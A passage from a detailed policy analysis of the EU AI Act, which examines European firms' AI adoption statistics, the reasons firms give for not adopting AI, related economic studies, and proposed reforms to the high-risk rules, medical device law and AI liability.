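Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the device reform, largely keeping the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. After the vote, the German association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept at least part of the exemption. TÜV-Verband's members test and certify products, so they would lose business from fewer checks. The full Parliament is due to vote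 in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). It would then have to agree on a final text with the Council.

HAI objected to Parliament's March plan because it relied on future delegated acts and standards to replace the AI Act's duties, with no guaranteed timing or scope. Olbrechts is also concerned about a gap and wants the Commission to write specific AI requirements into device law quickly, with clear dates. A fixed deadline like the one for machinery would help. Keeping the AI Act's duties in force until the new device rules apply would be safer still, because a late delegated act would then leave no gap.

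The hospital's duties need a separate solution. Olbrechts wants an annex of the device law to reflect the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the deployer's duties. But that annex sets requirements for devices, so it is poorly suited to rules on how hospitals train radiologists or monitor results. Germany already has national rules for organisations that operate medical devices, and other countries could write their own, but hospitals' duties would then vary by country. Lawmakers could avoid this by moving only the manufacturer's duties to the device law and leaving Article 26 in force for hospitals.

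Until the reform is settled, a manufacturer designing a device for sale in late 2028 has to prepare for AI Act duties that may never apply to it directly. Most of the work on data, testing and logs should be useful under either law, but work on the AI Act's formal requirements may be wasted. A hospital signing a long contract now can ask for access to the logs and for accuracy figures for different patient groups, so that it gets them whichever law applies.

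## The end of 2026: what adoption figures and studies show

European firms have taken up AI quickly since lawmakers adopted the AI Act, and in most surveys the firms that hold back cite a lack of skills more often than legal uncertainty. These findings don't settle the dispute over the high-risk duties, because those duties do not apply yet and most of the AI that firms report using is not high-risk.

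### One enterprise in five

In 2025, 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used at least one AI technology, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, published these figures in December 2025, before the AI Omnibus. The rate rose by 6.5 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

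Some of that increase may come from a wider definition. In 2025, Eurostat added generative AI to the seven AI technologies it already counted, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce. Many firms that use chatbots were probably already counted under "natural language generation", so it is hard to tell how much the change added.

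The table shows the countries with the highest and lowest rates. The country figures for 2021 come from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises*. Those for 2023 are calculated from the yearly changes given in EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*.

| Enterprises with 10 or more employees | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 24% | 15.2% | 27.6% | 42% |
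| **EU** | **7.7%** | **8.0%** | **13.5%** | **20.0%** |
| Romania | 1% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The Danish rate fell by almost nine points between 2021 and 2023 and then rose by almost 27. It is unlikely that more than a third of the Danish firms using AI stopped using it in two years. More probably, firms understood the questions differently or the sample changed. If a national rate can move that far for such reasons, it is a poor way to detect the effect of a law on a limited list of uses.

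The EU adoption rate hardly moved between 2021 and 2023, then more than doubled over the next two years, as lawmakers finished the Act and its first rules began to apply. The arrival of capable chatbots from late 2022 is a more likely cause of the increase than the Act, but nobody knows how fast adoption would have risen without the Act.

Larger firms are still much more likely to use AI. In 2025, 17% of enterprises with 10 to 49 employees used it, compared with 30% of those with 50 to 249 and 55% of larger ones. The website AI World reports that the gap between large and small enterprises widened from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025, and concludes that large ones are increasing their use more rapidly. That is true in percentage points, but in relative terms the share of small enterprises using AI grew faster between 2024 and 2025, by about 52% compared with 34% for large ones.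 The figures therefore give little support to the idea that firms' expectations of the Act are already holding back small firms in particular.

### One law, and rates from 5% to 42%

Denmark's AI adoption rate is eight times Romania's. The AI Act cannot explain that difference, because the same law applies in both countries. Denmark already had the highest rate in the EU and Romania the lowest in 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act.

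The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, an opinion column, concludes, as many defenders of the Act do, that regulation matters somewhat but shortages of skills and capital matter more. It reports that investors put about $194 billion of venture capital into American AI firms in 2025 and $15.8 billion into firms in the EU.

The spread between countries supports this argument only in part. A law that applies everywhere could lower every country's rate without changing their order. If the AI Act had cut adoption by a fifth in each country, Denmark would have reached 52.5% and Romania 6.5% without it, and Denmark's rate would still be eight times Romania's. The spread shows that other causes have large effects, but the law could also have had a large effect.

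Two in five Danish enterprises with at least ten employees use AI under the rules that have applied so far. This rules out the most sweeping complaint, that those rules prevent wide adoption of ordinary business AI. The high-risk duties may affect adoption differently, and their burden could vary by country. A Danish firm with a legal department and a capable national authority might find them easier to meet than a Romanian firm with neither.

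### Why other surveys give other rates

A December 2025 survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Commission produced a much higher figure. About 70% of firms reported some use of AI, according to Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*. They analysed answers from around 6,000 firms in 12 euro countries, including firms with fewer than ten employees, which Eurostat leaves out.

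Including small firms usually lowers an adoption rate, so the difference must come mainly from the question asked. The ECB survey counted even "very infrequent" use and included robotic process automation, which is software that carries out routine computer tasks, often without machine learning. Only 7% of the firms called their use significant. That share was about the same for small and large firms, whereas 87% of large firms and 60% of those with fewer than ten employees used AI at all.

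German surveys differ just as much. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann, 2026), published for the state-owned development bank KfW, reports that 20% of Germany's small and medium-sized companies use AI. *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) used a representative panel of about 15,000 workplaces and found that 24% used generative AI. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, published the highest figure in *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026), 41%, up from 17% a year earlier.

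| Survey | Firms covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU, 10 or more employees | 20% |
| ECB and Commission, December 2025 | 12 euro countries, all sizes | 70% (7% significantly) |
| KfW, published July 2026 | Germany, small and medium-sized | 20% |
| Workplace panel, July to November 2025 | Germany, workplaces | 24% (generative AI only) |
| Bitkom, published March 2026 | Germany, 20 or more employees | 41% |

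Eurostat's 20% is not comparable with the result of an American survey that counts occasional use. The closest match for comparing Europe with the United States is a study by Yotzov and colleagues, which Ferrando and colleagues cite. It found that about 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia use some form of AI, the same share as in the ECB survey.

The two surveys did not use identical questions, so American firms could still have a moderate lead. But the matching results make it unlikely that European firms lag far behind in trying AI, and the European Investment Bank (EIB) finding that Draghi cited in 2025 supports the same conclusion. Neither the surveys nor the EIB finding shows how deeply firms use AI, or how much they use it for particular purposes such as credit scoring.

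### What non-users give as their reasons

Among enterprises that had considered AI but did not use it, 70% told Eurostat in 2025 that a lack of expertise was a reason, 54% cited unclear legal consequences and 53% cited worries about data protection. Only 18% said AI would not be useful to them.

These percentages cover only the firms that had considered AI without using it, which made up 11.1% of all enterprises in the survey, as AI Council at BCCI explains. They therefore do not show that legal doubt kept half of Europe's non-users from adopting AI. Another 69% of enterprises neither used AI nor had ever considered it, and the survey does not include their reasons. Statistik Austria (2026) found the same pattern in Austria, which has a high adoption rate of 30%. There, 77% of enterprises without AI had never thought about using it.

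About 6% of all enterprises (54% of 11.1%) cited legal doubt. If all of them had adopted AI once their legal questions were answered, the EU's adoption rate would have been 26% instead of 20%. That six-point difference is a rough upper limit on the effect of legal doubt.

If a lack of expertise is enough on its own to stop a firm from adopting AI, clearer law could have increased adoption by less. About 30% of the firms that had considered AI did not cite expertise. Even if all of these firms cited legal doubt, they would make up only 3.3% of all enterprises, so clearer law would have raised the adoption rate to about 23% at most.

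The true effect could exceed these ceilings. Some firms may never have considered AI because they had heard that the rules were difficult, and some current users might use it more if the law were clearer. But "legal consequences" could refer to copyright, liability or data protection as easily as to the AI Act, so the high-risk duties must account for a smaller share than legal doubt in general.

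A related confusion appears in Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*. Only 2.1% of medium-sized enterprises called AI useless, from which Markeviciute infers that most firms see its value. The percentage is so low because its base includes the enterprises that already use AI and those that never considered it. The same data become more informative when one removes the users:

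| Enterprise size | Use AI | Cite legal doubt, share of all enterprises | Cite legal doubt, share of non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more employees | 20% | 6.0% | 7% |
| 50–249 employees | 30% | 7.5% | 11% |
| 250 or more employees | 55% | 8.1% | 18% |

Legal doubt is therefore more common among large firms that don't use AI than among small ones. The argument that fixed compliance costs burden small firms most can still hold. A company with its own lawyers is more likely to have considered AI and asked what the law requires, while a small firm may never consider AI, or may drop the idea before looking into the law.

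Firms in lagging and leading countries also give similar reasons for holding back, so their answers do little to explain why adoption differs between countries. In Bulgaria, 50% of the firms that had considered AI cited legal uncertainty, a slightly smaller share than in the EU as a whole, but Bulgaria's adoption rate is less than half the EU's. In the ECB survey, 27% of firms in the countries with the fewest users named a lack of skills, compared with 24% in the countries with the most.

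### How the question changes the answer

Legal uncertainty ranks higher as an obstacle in some surveys than in others. A Eurobarometer survey that the Commission published in October 2026 asked small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms about AI and "algorithmic management" (digital systems that help to organise and supervise work). High investment costs ranked first at 50%, followed by legal uncertainty at 49% and lack of expertise at 48%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

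In WKO's *Anwendung und Auswirkungen Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in Unternehmen* (2026), the Austrian business chamber's survey of its information and consulting firms, more firms cited legal doubt (39%) than missing expertise (34%). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed small and medium-sized firms for a report to the G7 countries. The Next Web reports that half of them named a skills shortage and 26% said they could not understand the digital rules they were supposed to follow.

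| Survey | Who answered | Most common reason | Legal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | Non-users that had considered AI | Lack of expertise, 70% | Unclear legal consequences, 54% |
| ECB and Commission, 2025 | All firms except significant users | Lack of AI skills, 25% | Data, privacy and ethical concerns, 19% |
| Eurobarometer, 2026 | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms | Investment costs, 50% | Legal uncertainty, 49% |
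| WKO, 2026 | Austrian information and consulting firms | No relevance, 52% | Unclear legal consequences, 39% |
| OECD, 2025 | Small and medium-sized firms | Skills shortage, 50% | Cannot understand digital rules, 26% |

The ECB percentages add up to about 100, which suggests that each firm named only one main reason. This partly explains why each percentage is low. The ECB list also had no separate entry for legal uncertainty, so a firm worried about the AI Act would probably have chosen "data, privacy and ethical concerns". Large firms chose that answer more often (23%) than small and medium-sized firms (16%).

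The sponsors also have interests. A business chamber represents members who want lighter rules, and the Commission wanted evidence for its digital reforms. Legal doubt still ranks second in the Eurostat survey, which has the least obvious slant. Firms that have looked at AI seriously often have this worry, and they usually also lack skills, a problem that no amendment of the AI Act would solve.

Concern about unclear legal consequences grew only slightly as the Act took effect. Among firms considering AI, the share that cited it rose from 52.5% in 2024 to 53.6% in 2025. The share that cited data protection rose faster, from 48.8% to 52.7%, although the GDPR had applied since 2018.

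### What goes together with high adoption

Economists can also look for the causes of adoption without relying on firms' own explanations. *Artificial Intelligence* (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026), a working paper for Britain's Productivity Institute, combines Eurostat's surveys from 2021 to 2025 with data on skills, management and regulation. It compares groups such as Austrian food manufacturers and Spanish telecoms companies, using 1,400 observations from 24 industries in 15 EU countries.

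They first controlled for average differences between countries, industries and years. Then they tested whether the groups in which more firms reported an obstacle also used less AI. They measured extensive use as the share of firms using at least three AI technologies.

The table shows the results for three kinds of worry. A value of −0.16 means that where the share of firms with that worry is one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between groups), extensive use is 0.16 standard deviations lower.

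| Worry | Average of 2021–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal doubt, privacy and ethics | −0.16 | no clear link |
| Cost | −0.11 | no clear link |
| Lack of skills or data, poor fit with the firm | no clear link | −0.27 |

Cette and colleagues suggest that legal and ethical doubts held firms back while the technology was new, and that a lack of skills and data became the main obstacle once adoption spread. If so, the complaint that legal uncertainty holds firms back was more accurate in 2023 than in 2026.

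The shift may be smaller than it looks, because the estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for legal and ethical worries runs from −0.27 to −0.05 in the earlier years and from −0.10 to 0.25 in 2025, so the two ranges overlap slightly. Firms that report one obstacle also tend to report the others, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Firms may also discover obstacles by using AI. Every obstacle except cost became clearly more common between 2021 and 2025, while adoption rose sharply.

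The method has a more basic limit when applied to the AI Act, which entered into force on the same day in all 15 countries. The economists remove changes that occurred everywhere in the same year, which also removes any effect the Act had on all firms alike. Their study can show whether worried industries adopt AI less than unworried ones, but not whether the Act lowered adoption overall.

Cette and colleagues also found that industries that rely heavily on digital skills used less AI in countries with stricter regulation of digital markets, a result that critics of EU regulation could cite. The measure of regulation dates from 2018 and covers competition rules, such as those on merger control and access to data, but not rules on high-risk AI. Countries also differed little on this measure, and Cette and colleagues call the result only indicative.

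AI use had firmer links with firms' capabilities. Industries with more computer training and specialists, and with more investment in management, used more AI. Strict rules on hiring and firing were associated with lower use in industries where staff change often. A government that wants more AI use could act on all of these without changing the AI Act.

*The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* (2026), a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, reaches a similar conclusion about skills using a different method. Its researchers used a language model to analyse the websites of more than three million firms in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. The share of firms whose sites showed they used or offered AI rose from 1% in 2016 to 12% in 2024. These firms were larger, younger and more often in cities, and their workers had better data skills.

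Data from company websites are useful because they do not depend on firms answering a questionnaire and they go back to before the AI Act. But they show only what firms choose to advertise. A supermarket that buys CV-ranking software has no reason to tell its customers, even though the supplier will mention its AI, so the method probably misses many deployers of high-risk systems. The data also end in the year the Act entered into force.

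### What firms gain from AI

If the rules deter some firms from adopting AI, the loss depends on how much AI would have helped them. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, estimates that adopting AI raises a firm's output per worker by 4% in the short run. It uses EIB survey data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States.

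Productive firms may adopt AI because they are well run, so simply comparing users with non-users would mislead. The researchers matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the Americans' adoption rate to predict the European firm's. A German car-parts supplier, for example, would count as more exposed to AI if similar American suppliers used it a lot. By design, this method filters out European influences on adoption, including European law, so it can measure the benefit of AI but not the effect of the rules.

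As an illustration, average output per worker would be about 0.04% lower if the AI Act stopped one firm in a hundred from adopting any AI, and about 0.4% lower if it stopped one in ten. The study does not show which figure is closer to the truth, which is the point in dispute. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, so the loss would be smaller if the rules mainly deterred small ones.

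Other studies offer weaker support for the 4%. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the chambers of commerce, also finds that higher AI use goes together with higher productivity, especially for image recognition and process automation. The ECB economists found no significant difference in productivity on average between firms that use AI and firms that don't, but they did find one among technology and research firms.

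### Two experiments with managers

An experiment can show cause and effect more directly. Researchers give different information to randomly chosen groups, so any difference in the groups' answers comes from the information or from chance.

The ECB survey included an experiment. About 80% of firms underestimated how many of their competitors had invested in AI, on average by 18 points. The researchers told some of the firms the true figure, and those firms raised their forecast of competitors' future adoption by roughly four points and their own planned AI investment rate by nearly two. This shows that news alone can change what a firm intends to spend, although the experiment did not concern regulation. A manager who hears that competitors are holding back on AI because of the AI Act might well do the same.

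Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar tested whether reading about regulation changes managers' plans for AI. They surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States. Before answering, randomly chosen groups read about a possible or existing form of regulation, such as a general law on algorithms, rules from the agency responsible for their industry, or a data privacy law.

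Managers who had read about AI regulation reported less intention to adopt AI. They also wanted to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff and buying AI software, and they attached more importance to safety and ethical questions. This supports the critics' claim that firms react to rules before the rules apply, but it also fits the defenders' claim that rules make firms more careful.

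The experiment is much weaker evidence about the size of the reaction in Europe. The managers stated their intentions minutes after reading about the rules, with no money at stake. A European personnel manager has had years to get used to the idea of the AI Act, can ask suppliers what they plan to do about it, and may find that the deployer's duties cost a few thousand euros. The experiment could also hardly capture the benefits defenders expect, because a short text about a law does not give a buyer better information about a product.

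### What happened after the GDPR

Economists can study how firms actually responded to the GDPR by comparing European firms with similar firms elsewhere, before and after it began to apply in May 2018. If, for example, investment rose by 10% in the United States and by 2% in Europe, they attribute the eight-point difference to the law, provided that nothing else affected the two groups differently. The fall in data storage cited in Draghi's report comes from such a comparison.

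Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that after the GDPR took effect, young technology firms in the EU received fewer venture capital investments than their American counterparts, and less money per deal. Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones.

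These results make it hard to argue that an EU digital law has no effect on investment or on the supply of products. They also support the argument that providers may withdraw, which is where the defenders' case is weakest. It is unclear how far the results apply to the AI Act.

The GDPR applies to far more products than the AI Act's high-risk duties will. Many of the apps that disappeared probably had few users, and their makers may have removed them rather than write a privacy notice. A bank or hospital that depends on an AI system has more reason to pay for compliance, and so does its supplier.

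Unlike the GDPR, which applied to old and new apps alike, the AI Act largely exempts older systems, so a third of the products on sale are unlikely to disappear suddenly in December 2027. The fall in new apps after the GDPR is a closer parallel, because a start-up that launches a ranking tool in 2028 will not be exempt.

### Research on the AI Act itself

Economists cannot yet make such a before-and-after comparison for the high-risk duties, because the duties have not taken effect. They can look for signs that firms are reacting in advance, but those signs are ambiguous even when they concern high-risk systems. If sales of hiring software jumped in 2027, for example, the reason might be confidence in the coming rules or a rush to qualify for the exemption. If sales fell, buyers might fear the duties or be waiting for the standards.

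Studies of the Act have so far focused on whether organisations are ready for it. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts, most of them in Germany, and received 15 answers to an online survey in early 2026. Participants considered the Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no systematic way to turn its duties into requirements engineers could test, or to keep evidence that a system met them.

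That is useful for designing a compliance tool, which was the researchers' aim. It cannot show how common the problem is, because the 15 respondents chose to answer and do not represent European industry. The researchers also did not ask whether anyone had dropped an AI project. Interview studies, including the Bertelsmann foundation's, can show how a rule causes problems but not how often.

Some larger figures are less well documented. A column in The Next Web cites "industry analyses" in which European and British developers report launch delays because of the Act in nearly six out of ten cases. The column does not identify the analyses or give the number of developers or the kinds of system involved. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, so some of these delays may have nothing to do with high-risk AI. Without those details, the figure justifies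 little more than further investigation.

### High-risk uses inside the total

Even if the high-risk duties already applied, the overall adoption rate would be a crude measure of their effect. The most common use of AI in Eurostat's 2025 survey was analysing written language, reported by 11.8% of enterprises. Among Austrian firms in the WKO survey that used AI or planned to, 82% named research as a use and 80% named writing or translating text. Most such uses carry few or no duties under the AI Act.

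Suppose that 1,000 firms are typical of Eurostat's survey, so that 200 use AI. Of these, 30 have a high-risk system, and six of the 30 use no other AI. If the Act led 15 of the 30 to give up their high-risk system, including three of the six, the adoption rate would fall from 20.0% to 19.7%, because the other 12 firms would still use other AI, such as a chatbot or a translation program. A fall that small would go unnoticed in a year like 2025, when the rate rose by 6.5 points.

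The surveys also miss many of the organisations that the duties apply to. Eurostat's headline rate, the EIB data and the 24 industries in the Productivity Institute's paper all exclude the financial sector, and with it the banks that score borrowers and the insurers that price life and health policies. Because these are surveys of enterprises, they also leave out the police forces, courts and benefit offices that account for much of Annex III.

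In the Eurobarometer survey of October 2026, 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms that took part used AI or algorithmic management. Of those users, 36% (about 15% of all the firms surveyed) used it to monitor performance and productivity, and 30% (about 13% of all the firms) used it for logistics, planning and staff scheduling.

Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, and AI that allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The share of firms with such a high-risk system is probably well below the 15%, since some of the tools contain no AI and some measure machines or whole departments. A rota program that only matches shifts to opening hours would not be high-risk. Still, the figure suggests that the employment rules could affect a sizeable minority of European firms, including many that do not think they use high-risk AI.

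In the same survey, 49% of firms said they did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff, which is relevant to the "trust gap" for which Mueller saw no evidence in 2021. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) summarises a survey of employees that found mostly positive experiences with AI but noted that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress.

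So there is a trust gap in one of the main high-risk areas, but the survey did not cover whether the AI Act can close it. A conformity assessment could reassure a manager who distrusts a ranking tool because nobody has checked it for bias, but not one who believes that people should make decisions about people.

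## Since August 2026: the reforms still being asked for

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but changed few of them. In July 2026 industry called the EU's deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far, as Stan reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026). Some proposals now under discussion would lighten the duties or move them into other laws. Others would add uses to the high-risk list, help people claim compensation or strengthen the authorities.

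### Raposo's case that the EU only bought time

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's main flaws lie in its design, so a later deadline does not fix them. Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and praises only one new rule, the ban on "nudifier" apps, because it fixes a specific problem.

Raposo complains that the same standards have to serve healthcare, policing and education. A standard that works in one of these sectors may be close to meaningless in another. The obvious remedy is a separate standard for each important use, such as recruitment or exam marking. The Commission could request these from CEN and CENELEC without amending the Act. The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants would get a test it could run, and the applicants would lose nothing. But the standards bodies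 needed three years for one general standard, so separate ones are unlikely to be ready by December 2027.

Raposo also doubts that regulatory sandboxes offer companies enough. Participants are protected from fines, but they remain liable for any harm they cause and receive no tax relief. The rules on data are unclear too. Article 59 lets some participants reuse personal data, while the GDPR has its own test for using data for a new purpose. A start-up that wants to test emergency triage software on a hospital's old patient records may not know whether it has to satisfy both Article 59 and the GDPR test.

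Lawmakers could settle the data question by adding a sentence to Article 59, although patients would lose a safeguard if it waived the GDPR's test. Freeing participating companies from liability would probably attract more of them, but patients harmed by the software during a trial might then get no compensation. A tax break would avoid both problems, though taxpayers would have to fund it.

These examples concern unfinished standards, scarce assessors and unclear powers, so they don't show that the duties themselves are excessive. Raposo names no high-risk duty that lawmakers should delete. The standard on quality management gained legal effect six weeks after the essay appeared, so the delay did allow some progress.

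Raposo is more persuasive in arguing that complexity benefits companies with enough lawyers, money and time. The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit that helps citizens' groups influence policy, agrees and adds that the people most affected by AI may be least able to challenge it under complex rules. It still wants to keep the protections, and warns that sandboxes must not become a regulatory shortcut.

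### What small developers still want

ACT, a trade group for small software developers, welcomed the relief for small mid-caps and the extra room for testing. It also listed six demands that the AI Omnibus had not met or had only partly met. The two right-hand columns of the table are an assessment of what each demand would involve.

| What ACT wants | What would have to change | Possible loss of protection |
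|---|---|---|
| Practical compliance tools and templates | Nothing in the Act | None |
| Relief from the general-purpose AI rules | Chapter V of the Act | Less information about the models inside other products |
| Lower compliance costs, not just later ones | The provider's duties | Depends on which duties lawmakers cut |
| Sandbox entry terms that suit small teams | The Commission's detailed rules | None, if supervision stays strict |
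| A single answer on how the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) fit together | Guidance, or the three laws | Depends on which rule gives way |
| Enough bodies to assess conformity | National budgets and procedures | None, unless countries accept weaker assessors |

Most of this list is therefore work for the Commission and national authorities, and would not weaken the law. The exceptions are lower costs and relief from the general-purpose rules. That relief could even hurt ACT's members. Most small developers build on other companies' models, and Chapter V requires the developers of those models to supply documentation. A start-up that turns such a model into recruitment software needs that documentation to meet its own high-risk duties.

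ACT argues that a later deadline does not reduce the cost of compliance, which ACT puts at hundreds of thousands of euros for a single product. It attributes this figure to the Commission's impact assessments, but the Commission's own estimate was far lower. The figure instead matches the 2021 CEPS study's estimate for a company that has to build a quality management system. A delay can also reduce the cost if the standards arrive in the meantime.

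The shortage of assessors is a real problem, but ACT is worried about December 2027, when the shortage will affect only members that make biometric systems. Members that make medical software have more reason to worry, but about August 2028.

### The Bertelsmann study

The most systematic list of reforms comes from a study that Philipp Hacker, Robert Kilian and Jana Costas wrote for the Bertelsmann Stiftung in November 2025, with support from the German AI Association. They conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose a varied set of companies and civil society organisations, from sectors such as banking, healthcare and car making.

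Most participants supported the Act's aims. Companies generally accepted the idea of sorting AI by risk, but they had trouble classifying their systems and finding out who in the supply chain was responsible for what. They complained about conflicting definitions, having to document the same thing under several laws, and having nobody to ask. Civil society organisations wanted stronger transparency rules and fewer loopholes, especially for biometric surveillance.

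Participants described or expected slower development, sceptical investors and avoidance of AI or high-risk products. Some saw compliance as a competitive advantage. The researchers also recorded "calculated non-compliance", in which a firm knowingly takes the risk of breaking the rules. Any survey would still count such a firm as an AI user, but the people it assesses would go without the Act's protection.

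The interviews took place less than a year before the original deadline and before the Commission proposed to move it. Some of the fear interviewees expressed may have eased since, but the confusion about definitions and responsibilities probably remains, because the AI Omnibus did little to clarify either.

By simplification, Hacker, Kilian and Costas mean clarifying the law rather than deregulating. Lawmakers have already acted on two of their topics, the deadlines and AI literacy. Their remaining proposals include proportionate documentation requirements, clearer rules on modified models, and changes to deployers' duties in Article 26 and the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. They also discuss adding high-risk sectors to Annex III, so not all of their reforms would reduce the law's requirements.

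They want to replace some rigid technical requirements with performance criteria. For a ranking tool, such a rule might require it to identify suitable men and suitable women at rates no more than five percentage points apart. A supplier with a good tool could then skip part of the paperwork on how it collected its training data. But a results test only protects the groups that someone thought to test. If the tool marks down applicants with disabilities and nobody measured that, the skipped paperwork might have revealed why.

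Clearer rules on modification would help companies that now forbid staff to adapt AI for fear of becoming providers. Lawmakers could, for example, let an employer retrain a ranking tool on its own records if a standard test showed no loss of accuracy and no new bias. This would remove a serious obstacle and reduce protection moderately, provided that someone checked the test results.

### Sector rules in place of one general law

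The study also recommends that more of the rules for AI in products should come from each product's own law. Products would move from Section A to Section B of Annex I, as machinery did in July 2026 and as medical devices may. Makers of lifts or toys would then deal with one main rulebook. As with machinery, the safeguards would depend on the Commission writing them into each law in time, and users of the products would no longer have duties under the AI Act.

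For AI at work, the three researchers propose a separate law under Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers social policy. It could align the rules on ranking and monitoring software with existing consultation rights. Employers might find it easier to follow than a general law on AI, and workers could gain protection.

Article 153 allows directives that set minimum requirements. Each country can add stricter rules, so a supplier of recruitment software could face up to 27 versions of the rules. The article also requires lawmakers to avoid burdens that would hold back small and medium-sized firms, which might limit the protection.

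If lawmakers kept the employment entry in Annex III, employers would have to follow two laws. If they deleted it, they would need another way to make software companies check training data and test for bias, because labour law mainly binds employers. The Commission has to consult employers' organisations and trade unions twice before it proposes such a law. The law could hardly take effect before the Annex III duties begin, and the researchers list it as a medium-term measure.

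Draghi's idea of judging AI by the harm it has caused would go further than either change.

### A shorter Annex III or a wider exemption

Removing a use from Annex III would be the simplest relief, because it would end every high-risk duty for that use. The European Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law. According to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The second condition is hard to meet, because removing the duties lowers protection if other laws do not protect people in the same way.

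There is also little sign of demand for removing uses from the list. The Commission published the report, its first yearly review of the list, on 20 May 2026. It had missed the August 2025 deadline, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026). The report draws on a consultation from June and July 2025 that received 547 responses. Most respondents did not support removing any use, and about 20% wanted to add uses or areas. Of the 409 organisations that took part, 150 were companies and 56 were civil society groups, so campaigners did not dominate the responses.

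The result is weaker than it sounds, because the Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. Many member states also saw no need for changes, mainly because they had no experience with the rules yet.

A wider exemption in Article 6(3) would help makers of supporting tools. The Commission can add to or modify the four exempt tasks by delegated act if it has concrete and reliable evidence that the systems concerned pose no significant risk. It might, for instance, exempt a program that summarises each job application without scoring it. The start-up that drops a product because it cannot tell whether the product is high-risk could then launch it. But a summary can leave out the reason for a career break, and the applicant might never learn that software wrote the summary.

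The Commission cannot use this power to lift the rule that systems which profile people are always high-risk. Parliament and the Council would have to approve any exemption for ranking tools or credit scoring, and it would remove protection from the people lawmakers wrote Annex III to protect.

### The uses that others want to add

Respondents who wanted a longer list of high-risk uses often pointed to essential services. Annex III covers life and health insurance but not motor or home insurance. It does not clearly cover software that screens tenants or decides who gets a telephone or electricity contract. Other respondents wanted to add debt collection, AI companions and mental health chatbots.

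The case for adding tenant screening to the high-risk list is strong, since software that ranks 50 people for a flat does much the same as software that ranks 50 people for a job. If the Commission added it, applicants would gain a right to an explanation, and letting agencies would take on the deployer's duties. A small agency that lets a few flats a year might well go back to reading applications by hand. The Commission decided for now to monitor these cases and collect evidence.

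It also looked at 3,791 incidents that the OECD's AI incident monitor recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. About 380, or a tenth, concerned areas in Annex III, including CV scanning and a system that wrongly flagged people on housing benefit for fraud. Annex III's list already covers a substantial part of these 380, and many of the rest involved political deepfakes.

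This supports keeping the present list more than cutting it, but the source is biased. The monitor collects mostly media reports from around the world, and these are more likely to cover a deepfake of a politician than software rejecting a tenant or job applicant, who may never know that there was an incident.

### Who pays when a high-risk system does harm

Some members of the European Parliament have proposed liability provisions to fill gaps in the AI Act and make compensation easier, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, who warned in 2022 about the Act's cost for small firms, complained that the Commission had neglected AI liability since the start of its mandate.

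The AI Act provides for fines, but these do not go to the people harmed. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a job they did not get.

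An applicant who lost €3,000 in wages because of a biased ranking might have to pay an expert €10,000 to prove it, and so would probably not sue. Rules like those in the withdrawn directive would make such claims realistic. They could also help adoption if they made clear whether the employer or the supplier pays, because employers currently risk paying for faults they had no way to find.

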